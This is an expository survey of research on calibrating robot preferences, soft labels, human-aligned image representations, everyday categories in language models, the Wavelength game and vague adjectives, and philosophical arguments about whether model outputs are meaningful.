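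Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tested the method with 12 real people, who taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Participants answered 100 questions about each feature. After just 25, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than plain distance, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. The sessions were long for teaching two features, at 70 to 90 minutes including practice and questionnaires.

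The participants disagreed about what the robot should do. Only 6 of the 12 shared a general preference about the distance from a person, and 7 shared one about the stove. A robot with factory settings based on the most common answer would therefore have suited only about half of them.

### Asking a language model instead

Language models can reduce the number of questions a robot has to ask because they have already learned a lot about what people usually want. In *InterPreT* (2024), a person corrects a robot in ordinary language, for example by saying that the red block is not on the coaster. A language model writes a short program that tests for "on" and revises it when the program's results conflict with the person's explanations. *ConceptTree* (2026) removes the person from this step. One model lists the concepts relevant to a task, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 labels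 whether each applies in a scene. The labels take little effort to produce, but they reflect how the model applies each concept, not how the user would.

A language model can also guess which features matter and leave the rest to the person. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that carries coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot learns a reward function from demonstrations, and 19 numbers describe each state. A few demonstrations fit many reward functions, since a path that avoids the laptop may happen to stay close to the person. The language model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function if its score changes when one of the other numbers changes.

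In simulation, this method reached the same performance as an earlier one with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. When the instruction was clear, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. When the instruction left something out, as in "Stay away", nearly half of the marked numbers were irrelevant. The researchers therefore had a second model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and fill in the missing words. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76 percent of the time, in a test with only six preferences.

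*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines speech with physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot or takes over the steering. The speech helps identify which feature the person meant to change. In simulated driving and object-handling tasks, the combination reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70 percent compared with physical corrections alone.

The next difficulty is how far to extend a lesson. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used a language model to infer the purpose behind a demonstration and apply it to new objects. After someone packs a paintbrush, the robot will also pack modelling clay if the model infers "pack art supplies", but not if it infers "set aside painting supplies". With more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the method did better than methods based on similar appearance or names. However, the model's inferences varied in how general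 they were, and it could not decline to answer when it was unsure.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets the user correct such guesses. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, extend it to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The robot still uses demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. In seven simulated navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX averaged 0.99, while three simpler methods averaged between 0.75 and 0.80.

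Twelve people then tried FLEX on a simulated arm by typing corrections. They rated it better at understanding their intent than two of the simpler methods, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the path the robot should take. The study therefore tested whether people could communicate a sensible preference they had been given, not whether they could teach their own. The researchers say that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

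FLEX also ignores part of what people say about distance. If a user types "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system checks that distance from the laptop is among its features but ignores "even further". To change how strongly the robot avoids the laptop, the user has to provide demonstrations, which the researchers describe as labour-intensive to collect.

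## Chairs, birds and furniture: everyday categories in image and language models

Most image models learn nouns such as "cup" and "furniture" from labels that give each picture one category, even when the people who labeled it disagreed. Researchers have tried training models on richer data, using either the full distribution of people's answers or their judgments about which things are alike. Others have examined whether language models organize everyday categories as people do.

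### Cups, fruit and diseases

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments in which people named drawings of cup-like containers. Some were about as wide as they were deep, and others were much wider. People called the narrowest ones cups. As the containers got wider, more people said "bowl", but they didn't all switch at the same width.

Labov also asked people to imagine the containers full of coffee or mashed potatoes. They started saying "bowl" at narrower widths when they imagined mashed potatoes. The drawings were the same in both cases, so a training label that called one a cup would suit it better when it held coffee than when it held mashed potatoes.

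In 1975 Eleanor Rosch published typicality ratings, which measured how well 552 items represented ten categories. Participants rated an orange as a very good example of a fruit and a squash as a poor one. Low typicality does not always put membership in doubt. A penguin, for example, is an unusual bird but clearly a bird.

McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people twice whether things belonged to a category. At first, 16 of 30 people said that a stroke is a disease and 14 said that it is not. The second time, 11 of the 30 changed their answer. People who answer at random change their answer about half the time, so 11 changes would fit a group in which about 22 people had no settled view. So the nearly even split in the first vote did not come mainly from two groups with different definitions of "disease".

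### What a single label discards

Researchers usually handle such disagreement by keeping only the majority answer. If six people call a blurred animal a cat and four call it a dog, the training label is "cat", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. A soft label keeps the proportions, 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", much as the votes behind comfort standards record how a group felt about a room.

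The choice of label changes what the network learns. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …)

Here p is the proportion the label assigns to each category, and q is the probability the network assigns to it. The table shows the loss for the blurred animal at two levels of confidence.

| Network's probability for "cat" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
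|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label pushes the network to give that label a probability close to 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of people's answers.

### CIFAR-10H

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested soft labels on a large scale in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They used the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture, from 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk and named the dataset CIFAR-10H.

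The researchers trained eight types of image network, once with the original single labels and once with the soft labels, then tested them on other pictures. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on a harder set where gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses.

These gains are small, but the networks' confidence estimates improved more. On the harder set, the average loss fell by 38 percent. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They were also about 5 percent better at choosing the correct second-best category.

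Peterson and colleagues also tested resistance to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the pixels slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. After a simple attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate with soft labels, one was equally accurate and two were less accurate. The largest improvement was from 17 to 29 percent. Under a stronger attack, which altered the pixels repeatedly, the loss grew more slowly with soft labels, but accuracy still fell to 1 percent, compared with 0 percent for networks with single labels.

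Any label that makes a network less certain might have produced some of these gains, so the researchers tried cheaper alternatives. One, mixup, blends two pictures and their labels. Another gives every cat picture the same soft label, based on how people answered for cats in general. The table shows how well the VGG network predicted people's answers on new pictures after each kind of training, with lower scores being better.

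| Training labels | Loss against people's answers |
|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.54 |
| Mixup | 0.47 |
| One soft label per category | 0.42 |
| One soft label per picture | 0.34 |

Information about which categories people often confuse, such as cats and dogs, therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, and information about which pictures confused them accounts for the rest. The advantage of soft labels was less consistent on two newer sets of test pictures, and mixup worked better than soft labels for at least one network.

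Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H comes from unclear pictures. They are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. A sharper photograph would usually show whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog, but more information about strokes would not necessarily settle whether a stroke is a disease. A soft label does not show whether people disagreed because the picture was unclear or because the category is vague.

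### Later tests of soft labels

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label on 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, chosen to include many difficult ones, and on two collections of text. In one collection, people rated how polite the text was, which they can disagree about even after reading every word. In the other, they judged whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither.

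Soft labels did not make the networks more accurate on the pictures or on politeness. On sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 52 to 55 percent. The clearer gain was in how closely the networks' probabilities matched the spread of people's answers. The gap, measured by a statistic called KL divergence, shrank by 32 percent for pictures, 16 percent for politeness and 13 percent for sentence pairs. (Singh and colleagues give 32 percent as the average for all three, but their own figures average about 20 percent.)

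The researchers argue that when people have good reasons to disagree, a model should learn the spread of their answers, and that the majority answer distorts it. This is persuasive for politeness, since a predicted 60–40 split gives the user information that the single label "polite" leaves out. It is less persuasive for blurred images of animals, because each image has a correct answer and some people got it wrong.

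Soft labels are also expensive to collect, and label smoothing, a cheaper method, might do nearly as well. It takes a little probability from the labelled category and divides it among the others, without collecting more human judgments. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including the one that introduced CIFAR-10H, did not compare soft labels with a range of smoothing levels. Smoothing makes a network less confident about every picture by the same amount, so it should not help the network learn which pictures people disagree about, but it might still account for some of the gains in robustness.

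Collecting more answers can also change the majority label. If the original label was wrong, correcting it may improve a network whether or not the new label is soft. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these effects using pictures of digits. They asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and collected about six people's answers per picture. They trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

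The new majority label differed from the original label for about 3 percent of real handwritten digits. On the digits that people disagreed about, one network scored 72 percent with the original labels, 70 percent with the new majority labels and 74 percent with soft labels, measured against the original labels. Pavlovic and colleagues found that the larger benefit of soft labels was better calibration on difficult pictures. The network's probabilities were closer to the spread of people's answers, and fewer than 51 judgments per picture were enough to achieve this.

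The researchers also used ambiguous digits that a computer had made by blending two others, and took the labels from a model. For about a third of these pictures, people's most common answer differed from the model's. Networks learned the model's labels easily, but their uncertainty did not match people's. A developer who replaces human soft labels with a model's probabilities may therefore teach a network to be unsure about the wrong pictures.

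### The odd one out

Soft labels record which names people confuse, but little about how categories relate to one another. Hardly anyone mistakes a cat for a fox or a starfish, yet most people would group the cat with the fox. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes Google DeepMind research, published in *Nature* in November 2025, that used such judgments to reorganise image models.

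In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least fits with the other two. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and image models pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

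An image model can take the test because it turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. The similarity S of two pictures is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in their lists and adding up the products. In the simplest version, the probability that the fox and the cat are the closest pair, which makes the starfish the odd one out, is

exp(S(fox, cat)) / [exp(S(fox, cat)) + exp(S(fox, starfish)) + exp(S(cat, starfish))]

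Suppose the three similarities are 1, 2 and 0. The model then picks the starfish with a probability of 0.24 and the cat with a probability of 0.67. If training changes the similarities to 3, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the starfish rises to 0.84.

People had already made millions of these judgments for a dataset called THINGS, but it covers only 1,854 kinds of object. A large model trained directly on so few pictures memorises them and loses other abilities. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, avoided this problem in three steps:

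1. They left an existing image model unchanged and trained a simple transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b, to predict people's choices in THINGS and how uncertain those choices were. The result was the "teacher".
2. The teacher grouped pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The researchers drew sets of three, with two pictures from one group and one from another, and the teacher estimated which was the odd one out. This produced AligNet, a dataset of millions of artificial judgments.
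3. They trained other image models, the "students", to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The first step builds on *Human alignment of neural network representations*, a 2022 paper that used a similar transformation. As in Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, the students can inherit the mistakes of the teacher model that labels their examples. On new THINGS questions, the teacher's answers matched people's 61.7 percent of the time. The researchers thought the highest possible score was 66.7 percent, because people disagree with one another.

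Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people to test the student models. Some sets contained things from very different categories, some contained things from a single category, and others tested whether a model could find the boundary between categories. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

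| Type of set | Models before training | Models after training | One person compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57 percent | 66–69 percent | 62 percent |
| Same category | 46–63 percent | 59–63 percent | 66 percent |
| Category boundary | 70–94 percent | up to 93 percent | 89 percent |

The models improved most on broad comparisons. Before training, they could already distinguish many kinds of object, but their representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruit, perhaps because the pictures had similar colours or backgrounds. After training, their representations of lizards were closer to those of other animals. A model that scores above 62 percent predicts the majority's choice better than one typical participant does, as an average often will, but this does not mean that it understands the categories better than people do.

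Training also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. For broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The new representations also helped with ordinary image tasks. When the models learned categories from a single example of each, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs selected because image models usually misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These tests used difficult pictures of familiar things and did not cover situations where people have no settled use for a word such as "chair".

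Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better image models had done before training, but worse than those image models did after training. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Another limit of the method, which Labov's cups illustrate, is that it gives each picture only one representation, so the similarity between two pictures never changes. But similarity depends on what a person has in mind. A kitchen knife goes with a spoon when someone is laying the table, and with a saw when someone needs to cut a rope. The researchers acknowledge that their models do not account for this kind of context, and that people's judgments may differ between individuals and cultures.

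### Categories inside language models

A language model also turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (*From Tokens to Thoughts*, 2025) compared these embeddings with typicality and membership data from studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They digitised 1,049 items in 34 categories and tested more than 40 open models with up to 72 billion adjustable numbers.

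The researchers first tested whether the models grouped the items as the psychologists had. They used k-means, a standard procedure, to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories, putting items with similar embeddings together. They then used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to measure how closely the two groupings agreed. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance.

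AMI measures how much the model's group tells us about the human category. Suppose there are 100 birds and 100 pieces of furniture, and the model forms two groups of 100, each 90 percent correct. Before we know an item's group, our uncertainty about whether it is a bird is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once we know the group, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

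Knowing the group therefore removes 0.53 of the original 1 bit. A random grouping of 200 items would remove less than 0.01 bits, so correcting for chance barely changes the result, and the AMI is about 0.53. The models in the study reached about 0.55 on average, which in this simple example would mean that more than 90 percent of the items were in the right group.

Each model transforms the embeddings through many layers in sequence, and 0.55 is the average for each model's best layer. The researchers chose that layer by comparing it with the human categories, which makes the models look somewhat better than choosing a layer in advance would. The first-layer results are harder to interpret because Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45, but their results for separate datasets are all lower, ranging from about −0.02 to 0.29.

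The second test was typicality. If a model's embeddings reflected it, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's ratings, using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n items it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

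Suppose people rank five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken and penguin, while a model's order is eagle, chicken, robin, sparrow and penguin. Four birds are two places out, so the sum of squared differences is 16 and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / 120 = 0.2

Most of the models scored below 0.2. The table gives the first-layer results for four of them on each set of ratings.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
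|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large (2018) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec is a simple method that gives each word a single embedding based on the words that appear near it. It scored higher than Llama 3.1, even though it cannot answer questions and Llama 3.1 can explain why a penguin is an unusual bird. This is a reason to doubt that the first layer contains everything a model has learned about typicality. Shani and colleagues also tested later layers, where the correlations were mostly weak too. But for each model they used the layer that best separated the categories, and another layer might have represented typicality better.

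### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from a third test. They scored each way of grouping the items by adding two costs:

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is how much information the grouping gives about which item someone means, so it is lowest when everything is in one group. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. β sets the relative weight of complexity and spread, and the researchers used β = 1.

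The models' groups scored as more efficient overall than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress information heavily, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help them reason flexibly.

However, the comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses groups to reduce spread and so should score well on a measure that includes spread. The human categories were ones that psychologists had chosen to study, and nobody designed them to be compact. The experiment also did not measure flexible reasoning, so the explanation for the difference is an interpretation. Among 13 models that Shani and colleagues checked, L was not significantly related to scores on a general knowledge test.

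### Embeddings compared with answers

People in the original experiments answered questions about typicality, but this study examined embeddings without asking the models anything, and the two methods can give different results. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, well above the correlations in the embedding study. The two studies used different models and methods, so the difference between the figures is only a rough guide. It does show that a chatbot may answer typicality questions well even if the embeddings of open models match human ratings weakly.

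Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their developers do not release the embeddings, but anyone can ask those models for ratings. A model's answers matter more than its embeddings to a user who wants a list of typical furniture, but the reverse is true for a developer building a search tool that ranks items by closeness to the word "furniture".

Good ratings do not guarantee good examples, though. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and hammers, then gave eight open models the same task. The researchers counted a model's example as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian web text. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion adjustable numbers, produced valid examples 82 percent of the time, and the worst did so 53 percent of the time.

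Many of the invalid examples extended a real pattern too far. A model invented a "red California fir" from real names such as "red fir" and "Douglas fir", and it went from a five-armed candelabrum to one with thirteen arms. The models did best on food, where 85 percent of examples were valid, and worst on plants, where 52 percent were. People also listed the most types of food and the fewest types of plant, so both people and models may be limited by how often anyone mentions the more specific names. Overall, Pedrotti and colleagues found low agreement between the models' categories and people's.

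### Which name to use

A model that can name a thing in many ways still has to pick one name. People usually pick the basic-level name, such as "dog". Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two small open models do the same. They showed each model 28,250 pictures from 565 basic-level categories and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words".

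Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name in 60 percent of its descriptions, and Molmo in 52 percent. Sawyer and colleagues conclude from these rates, both above 50 percent, that the models prefer basic-level names as people do. That threshold is low, since about 99 percent of the names in Rosch's 1976 experiment were at the basic level.

The tasks differed, and the scoring probably made the models look worse. A program searched each description for the exact category name, so a reasonable synonym could count as a failure. Without the request for few words, the models wrote long descriptions that might mention both a "passenger plane" and a "plane", and the researchers saw no clear preference.

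The researchers then asked the models to name the relevant kind of expert and answer as one. Basic-level names fell to 54 percent for Llama and 49 percent for Molmo. Human experts also use fewer basic-level names, choosing more specific ones instead. But the models had to introduce themselves as experts first, and the researchers cut off every answer after 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so some answers may have ended before the model named the object. The scoring also did not check whether the other names were more specific. To show that a model names things as an expert does, a test would need to count how often it replaces names like "bird" with more specific ones like "sparrow".

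## Placing clues between hot and cold: language models in the game Wavelength

A language model learns the word "hot" without being given a threshold, from text that seldom states the temperature. Researchers can check whether it has learned something close to people's thresholds by asking people and models to place the same words on a numbered scale, as players do in the party game Wavelength. The best models of early 2025 gave nearly the same average answers as people, but the models' answers varied less.

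### An earlier test with "strong"

In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Benjamin Lipkin and colleagues tested whether a model could skip the RSA calculation and estimate a threshold directly. They used OpenAI's Codex and an imaginary tug-of-war contest. A short program told the model that players' strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The model then had to translate sentences such as "Jack is strong" into code of the form

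strength of Jack > θ

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to values of θ from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, with the thresholds that about 30 people set using a slider.

The model put most of the probability above 50 for "strong" and shifted it higher for "very strong", as people did. It set the threshold for "weak" too high and matched people on only some sentences containing "not". The four-year-olds tested by Barner and Snedeker had a similar difficulty with "short".

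Another 30 people took part in a test of comparison classes. The program now described beginner, intermediate and professional leagues with mean strengths of 30, 50 and 70. Some sentences named the league, as in "very strong for a beginner", and others implied it, as in "someone new to the game". The model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences.

That score calls for some caution because half of the sentences said "at least average strength", which is not vague. The model matched people on eight of the nine vague sentences. The standard for a match was also lenient, because the model's probabilities only had to be closer to people's answers than shuffled probabilities would be. The program also supplied the mean and spread of each league, so the test showed that Codex could combine a comparison class with a distribution it was given, but not that it had learned such a distribution from text.

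*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) found that models including GPT-4 knew a good deal about which adjectives share a scale, such as "warm" and "scalding", and which are stronger. The models were worse at predicting the inferences listeners draw from these words, which vary from word to word. People who hear that rain is "likely" tend to conclude that it is not certain, but people who hear that something is "good" do not tend to conclude that it is not excellent.

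### Early winter

In Wavelength, one player sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot at 0 and cold at 100, and a target number hidden from the others. That player gives a clue and the others guess the number, all without being given a distribution.

For *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), researchers chose 50 of the more than 200 pairs of opposites in the published game, preferring pairs that depend more on common sense than on personal taste. The pairs included hot and cold, cheap and expensive, snack and meal, and blue and green. Each pair had two targets, making 100 problems.

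The researchers recruited 708 people in the United States. For each problem, five people each wrote a clue and the researchers added a sixth. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot to cold, the clues were "coatless", "iced coffee", "refrigerator", "temperature", "Colorado mountains" and "early winter". Fifteen people guessed the number from each clue, and the researchers kept "early winter" because it brought the guesses closest to the target. They then collected 25 more guesses for it. The mean of all 40 was 76.3, slightly colder than the target.

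People had to supply a comparison class to make this guess. A number in the seventies is reasonable for a 5 °C day if the scale runs from the hottest to the coldest weather of the year, but on a scale from boiling water to ice, the same day would be at 95. The researchers raise the same question about "jeans", which could be long for trousers or for clothing in general.

### How close the models came

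The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of the open models Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They asked for answers in three ways. With direct prompting, the model answered immediately, while with chain-of-thought prompting it wrote out its reasoning first. In the RSA version, a program adjusted the model's answers to account for the clues a speaker might have given for other numbers. The instructions included a few worked examples, such as "tangerine" at 50 between red and yellow, but the models had no training on the game.

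A model can answer differently each time, so the researchers used its mean answer as its guess, calculated either from the probability it gave each number or from 32 repeated answers.

The average of people's guesses missed the target by 9.0 points. Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, missed by 9.9 when it reasoned first. The smallest Llama model missed by about 22 points even with RSA, which is little better than the roughly 25-point miss from always answering 50. In each family of models, the best model's guesses typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's mean guesses.

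These scores compare models with the average guess of 40 people. A single person would usually miss by more, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The researchers had also kept the clues that people guessed best, and they counted the 15 guesses used to choose each clue towards the human score. This made people look slightly better than they would have with clues chosen another way.

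RSA did not make the best models noticeably better at guessing. The researchers suspected poor alternative clues, but swapping in clues from stronger or weaker models made little difference. A more likely cause is that the models were overconfident. RSA shifts probability between numbers, so it has little effect when a model has already put nearly all of it on one or two. The models may also have been reasoning in a similar way already. When Qwen3 placed "soup" on the scale from snack to meal, its reasoning covered both a small can eaten on the go and a bowl with salad and bread before it settled on 60.

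### Why the spread matters

People's guesses were more spread out than the models' answers. The researchers measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that guesses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that ten people each guess 60, 70, 80 and 90 for "early winter", while a model answers 75 every time. The means are identical, but the distance is

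(15 + 5 + 5 + 15) / 4 = 10 points

Knowing the average of people's answers is enough to win the game. But how people use the word "cold" determines what counts as cold, so the spread of their answers matters here too, as it did for politeness.

Suppose people call a drink cold when it is below a threshold, and their thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. About a quarter of people would then call a drink at 12 °C cold. A model with the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5 °C would predict that almost nobody would. It would treat a borderline case as a clear one and have no reason to ask what threshold a particular person uses.

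The spread of guesses in Wavelength, however, comes both from disagreement between people and from each person's own uncertainty. The data can't separate the two because each person gave only one guess per clue. Running one model 40 times is also a poor substitute for asking 40 people, because the model's answers may vary much less. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) tested how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". It reports that the model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only", at a setting that many researchers expect to produce human-like variety.

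A developer can instead ask the model to estimate what share of people would give each answer. A model might describe people's disagreement correctly even if its own answers hardly vary.

### Writing clues

When the models wrote clues, RSA helped much more. The program had a model write 32 possible clues, then favoured those that the same model, acting as listener, would connect with the target. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the target for clues written by Qwen3 32B and by people.

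| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B guessing | Llama 3 70B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3, direct with RSA | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3, reasoning with RSA | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

With Qwen3 as the listener, the best method cut the error by more than half and beat the human clues. With people as listeners, it cut the error by a quarter, and the human clues were better. Qwen3 had helped choose clues that fit how it interpreted the words, so its guesses overstated how well people would understand the clues. A developer who used only a model to judge the clues would have wrongly concluded that the method's clues were better than the human ones.

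The comparison with people also puts the model at some disadvantage, because each human clue was the best of six according to human listeners. The gap might have been smaller if human listeners had also picked the best of several clues from the model.

For a target of 60 on the scale from short to long, Qwen3's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84. RSA replaced it with "novella", which they placed at 49. They placed a human's clue, "Hollywood movie", at 59.

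The researchers conclude that models can learn much of this skill from text, but that explicit reasoning about the listener still helps. This partly answers Tessler and Goodman's open question about learning from text alone. The models had no built-in template for gradable adjectives, yet the larger ones could place words on scales they had not practised, at least when the answer was a number.

### Newer models

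No published study seems to have repeated this test with the strongest models of late 2026. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest, using a competitive version of the game with models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two teams heard the same clue, and the player giving it had to help a teammate more than the opponents. The teammate's guess was closer to the target than the opponents' in only about a third of rounds.

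This is weak evidence about thresholds. If both teams understood a clue equally well, the teammate would be closer in at most half of the rounds, and in fewer if the two teams often tied. So the low score could mean the clues were clear to everyone. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that players often misjudged how a teammate would interpret a clue, but had no human players to compare them with.

Other tests suggest that the spread was still missing. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was given another. For example, they rated how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 items, and each model rated every item 30 times.

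The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings near the middle, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. People's ratings varied more than Gemini 3's on every item. The models matched people worst on items in the middle, where people also disagreed most with each other. When a second group of people rated 30 of the items, their ratings varied about as much as the first group's, so the variation was not specific to one group.

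In a broader comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, including physical events, moral judgment and language. Larger and newer models came closer to people's average answers, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. On text experiments, the best model's answers explained 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers, while the averages from one half of the human participants explained 93 percent of the variation in the other half's.

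Most of those experiments are not about vague words, so the lower figure does not contradict the high correlations in Wavelength. It suggests that Wavelength is one of the easier tasks for matching people's answers. Wu and colleagues also found that a model's repeated answers were too alike to represent a population, so they asked the models to state a distribution instead.

### Can a model mean anything by "tall"?

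A model may place "tall" where people do without meaning anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In their example, a babysitter says that a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall is "quite tall". He is tall for a five-year-old, since the average height at that age is 102 to 109 cm (a figure the philosophers took from ChatGPT), but not compared with people in general. They argue that the babysitter has said something true because she intended to compare him with other children. A language model has no such intention, so the same sentence from a model would be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

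They acknowledge that a model might take the comparison class from a user's prompt. If someone asks whether Malik is tall for his age, the comparison class is people his age. This exception covers many ordinary conversations, but not cases where a model writing a report chooses the word "tall" itself.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base part of their case that models lack intentions on how models process text. A model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans. They add that a model assigns the word "bat" the same list of numbers whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

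That is true only when the word enters the model. Later layers change the numbers according to the surrounding words, and Lin and colleagues relied on this when they measured the information models encode about adjectives. The internal marker that Song found in vision-language models might also help select a comparison class. Such a mechanism matters to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument because they accept that intentions can be unconscious links between an internal representation and what someone says. They could still deny that the mechanism represents actual children rather than patterns in text about children.

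Other philosophers reject the demand for intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words get their reference from their history in a community. Someone who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to refer to him, and a model trained on the community's text might do the same. This argument is more convincing for names than for "tall", because the community's use of "tall" doesn't settle what a tall thing is being compared with.

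For gradable adjectives, a better reply is that salience, rather than the speaker's intention, determines the comparison class. A model's "tall" would then have a definite meaning whenever the conversation made one class stand out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against such views mainly from a case involving the word "bat". Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that it is a bat, though everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she spoke falsely, which suggests that her intention outweighed the obvious reading. Readers who do not share that judgment have less reason to accept their conclusion.

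Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful because the original was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a text, while a model follows only the text's statistical patterns. If a community used all the same sentences with different meanings, a model trained on its text would turn out the same. But the meanings of many words would have to change together for the sentences to stay the same. If only "hot" and "cold" swapped meanings, people would write different sentences about ice, and the model would learn different patterns.

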